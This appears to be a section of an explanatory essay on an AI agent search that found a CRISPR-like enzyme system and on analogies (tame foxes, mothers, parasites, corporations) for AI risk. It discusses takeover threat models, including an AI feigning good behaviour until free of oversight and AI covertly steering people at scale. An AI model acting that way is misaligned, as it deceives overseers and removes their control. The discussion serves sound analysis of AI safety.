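*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they worked. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noticed a long row of evenly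 spaced repeats that resembled part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

The search took 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, someone reading full time would need more than five years to read that much text. The familiar figure of 950 agents comes from a count of 949 sessions. Some sessions may have run one after another, so fewer agents may have been working at any one time.

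Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that this information had been used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

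Other biologists questioned whether it was a discovery. According to a widely shared post described in *Media Monitor* (2026), finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Nobody yet knows what this one does. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. According to the report, the search ran without human intervention, but in a later phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

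The critics dispute who deserves the credit but not the scale, which is what matters for copying and speed. If Anthropic is right about the training data, its agents took less than a day to notice a pattern that specialists had noticed during years of work. If Mestre's worry was justified, part of the agents' success came from what his team had told Claude. In either case, people chose the question, owned the computers and did all the laboratory work.

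The laboratory work also limits how much speed can achieve. If a share s of a project has to proceed at its old pace and the rest goes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With a fifth of the work in the laboratory and the rest a thousand times faster, the project finishes only about five times sooner.

### Tame foxes

Because people select AI systems for their behaviour, domesticated animals may be a better comparison than gorillas. The best-known domestication experiment began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and later took it over, reported in 1999 that his team had usually let fewer than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. After ten generations, 18% of the cubs were in the tamest class, meaning that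 they whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. By the late 1990s, 70% to 80% were in that class.

Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which became famous as evidence that selecting for tameness brings a set of other changes. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2020. The foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century, and some of the supposedly new traits had appeared there long before Belyaev began. Because his experiment did not start with wild foxes, it can't show how quickly a wild species becomes domesticated. The criticism doesn't undermine the main result, that selection made the foxes much tamer.

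The fox-breeding experiment favours the view that people can make AI safe by selecting for good behaviour over many versions. Critics point out that the foxes came from fur farms rather than the wild, but this strengthens the likeness, since developers also start with a mind that isn't wild, a model that has learned from human writing. The comparison fails because a fox can't work out what the breeder is looking for and pretend to be tame until it has left the farm. A fox also never becomes more capable than the breeder, so the experiment doesn't test whether tameness would survive that change.

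### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants people to be like a baby and AI like its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*), a comparison in which the weaker party does well. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI permanently subservient would not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. illuminem adds that he considers a baby and its mother the only workable model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

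Babies get their mothers to feed them at three in the morning, so the more intelligent party doesn't always get its way. But a baby can only get its mother to look after it, which she already wants to do, and she decides nearly everything else. People in that position with AI systems would be safe but not in charge, and unlike babies, they would not grow up to take over.

The biology is also a poor fit. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when:

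r × B > C

Evolution can favour helping a relative if the helper's loss in reproduction is less than the relative's gain multiplied by how closely they are related. A mother and child have a relatedness of a half, so help can evolve if she loses less than half of what the child gains. An AI system is not related to people, so engineers would have to produce its concern for them by training, with the same difficulty as for any other goal. Even evolved care can go wrong, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick several times its own size because it responds to an open beak and a begging call. A machine with a maternal instinct might similarly respond to whatever signs of human welfare its training had rewarded. Agar reports Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces.

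When Hinton repeated the proposal in New York in 2026, cognitive scientists argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or just a tool for making predictions, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). A tool would have no instincts, maternal or otherwise.

### Parasites

Intelligence does not protect an animal from parasites. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can reproduce sexually only inside a cat. In 2000, Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald reported that infected rats had lost their normal aversion to the smell of cats, which would make them easier to catch. A fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but it makes an ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws onto it, then grows out of the ant's body and drops spores on the ground below.

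Butterick's prediction about AI is close to this, although he doesn't mention parasites. He expects the dangerous kind of AI to be "brutally stupid" and to cause no visible symptoms for a long time, because people would resist it if they noticed. It would influence people through messages, as advertising networks and social media already do. If he is right, AI could gain control without exceeding humans in general ability, which is step 3 of the ape comparison.

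A parasite's control is very specific, however. The fungus can make an ant bite a leaf but nothing else, and it evolved this ability over a great many generations in the same few hosts. Humans also notice when something is making them ill, and can study and treat it. The comparison supports concern about narrow systems that influence people on a huge scale, but it gives little reason to expect such a system to run a country or handle an unfamiliar situation.

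### Corporations

Grace applies the standard argument for AI risk to corporations. A corporation is more capable than any one person and pursues goals, such as revenue, that don't quite match what people want. Nobody knows how to give it perfect goals, and it can use its abilities to gain more power. By this reasoning, corporations should already have taken control of the future. They do cause harm, but few people think they will drive humanity extinct, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

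Someone could reply that companies consist of people, or that they aren't intelligent or consistent enough to take over. Grace accepts that these may be good replies, but an argument about AI then has to include them. The first is probably the most important, because employees can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist, and a company can't think much faster than they do. People would lose much of that protection if a company consisted mostly of AI agents.

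The East India Company is an example of a company that did take control. It was founded to trade in spices, but by 1765 it was collecting the taxes of Bengal, and a few decades later it had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The British state took over its territories in 1858. A government eventually brought a very powerful corporation under control, but only after about a century, too late to help many of the Indians the company had ruled. The comparison favours treating AI as a serious problem that laws can manage, as long as governments act while they are still stronger.

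### Choosing the comparison

Most of these comparisons also work with the roles reversed, and the conclusion then changes.

| Comparison | With AI in the first role | With AI in the second role |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder and animal | AI keeps people as livestock | People make AI tame |
| Parent and child | AI looks after people | People bring AI up to behave well |
| Parasite and host | A simple AI steers people | People steer an AI cleverer than they are |
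| Company and employee | AI is powerful, and laws restrain it | AI does the job it was given |

Butterick fears that AI will be the breeder and people will become "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture". Agar prefers to compare people to parents and AI to their child, an idea borrowed from Turing, who suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. Hinton prefers the reverse, with AI as the parent. They disagree about whether people or AI will be more capable and whether people can shape AI's goals, and each has assumed an answer in choosing a comparison.

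The same person may also choose different comparisons for different purposes. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton used that phrase in October 2026 while joining 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI. The alien comparison suggests containing AI, while the mother comparison suggests designing it carefully. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) presents the mother comparison alongside one to a tiger cub that grows up and eats the family. A tiger is less intelligent than its owners, so the tiger comparison makes AI seem dangerous for a different reason than the gorilla comparison does.

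Mixing comparisons doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 90% chance of taking control if the gorilla is the right guide, and a 10% chance if the fox is. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on the gorilla gets one answer, and someone who puts 70% on the fox gets another:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

Neither figure contains any information about an actual AI system unless the weights do.
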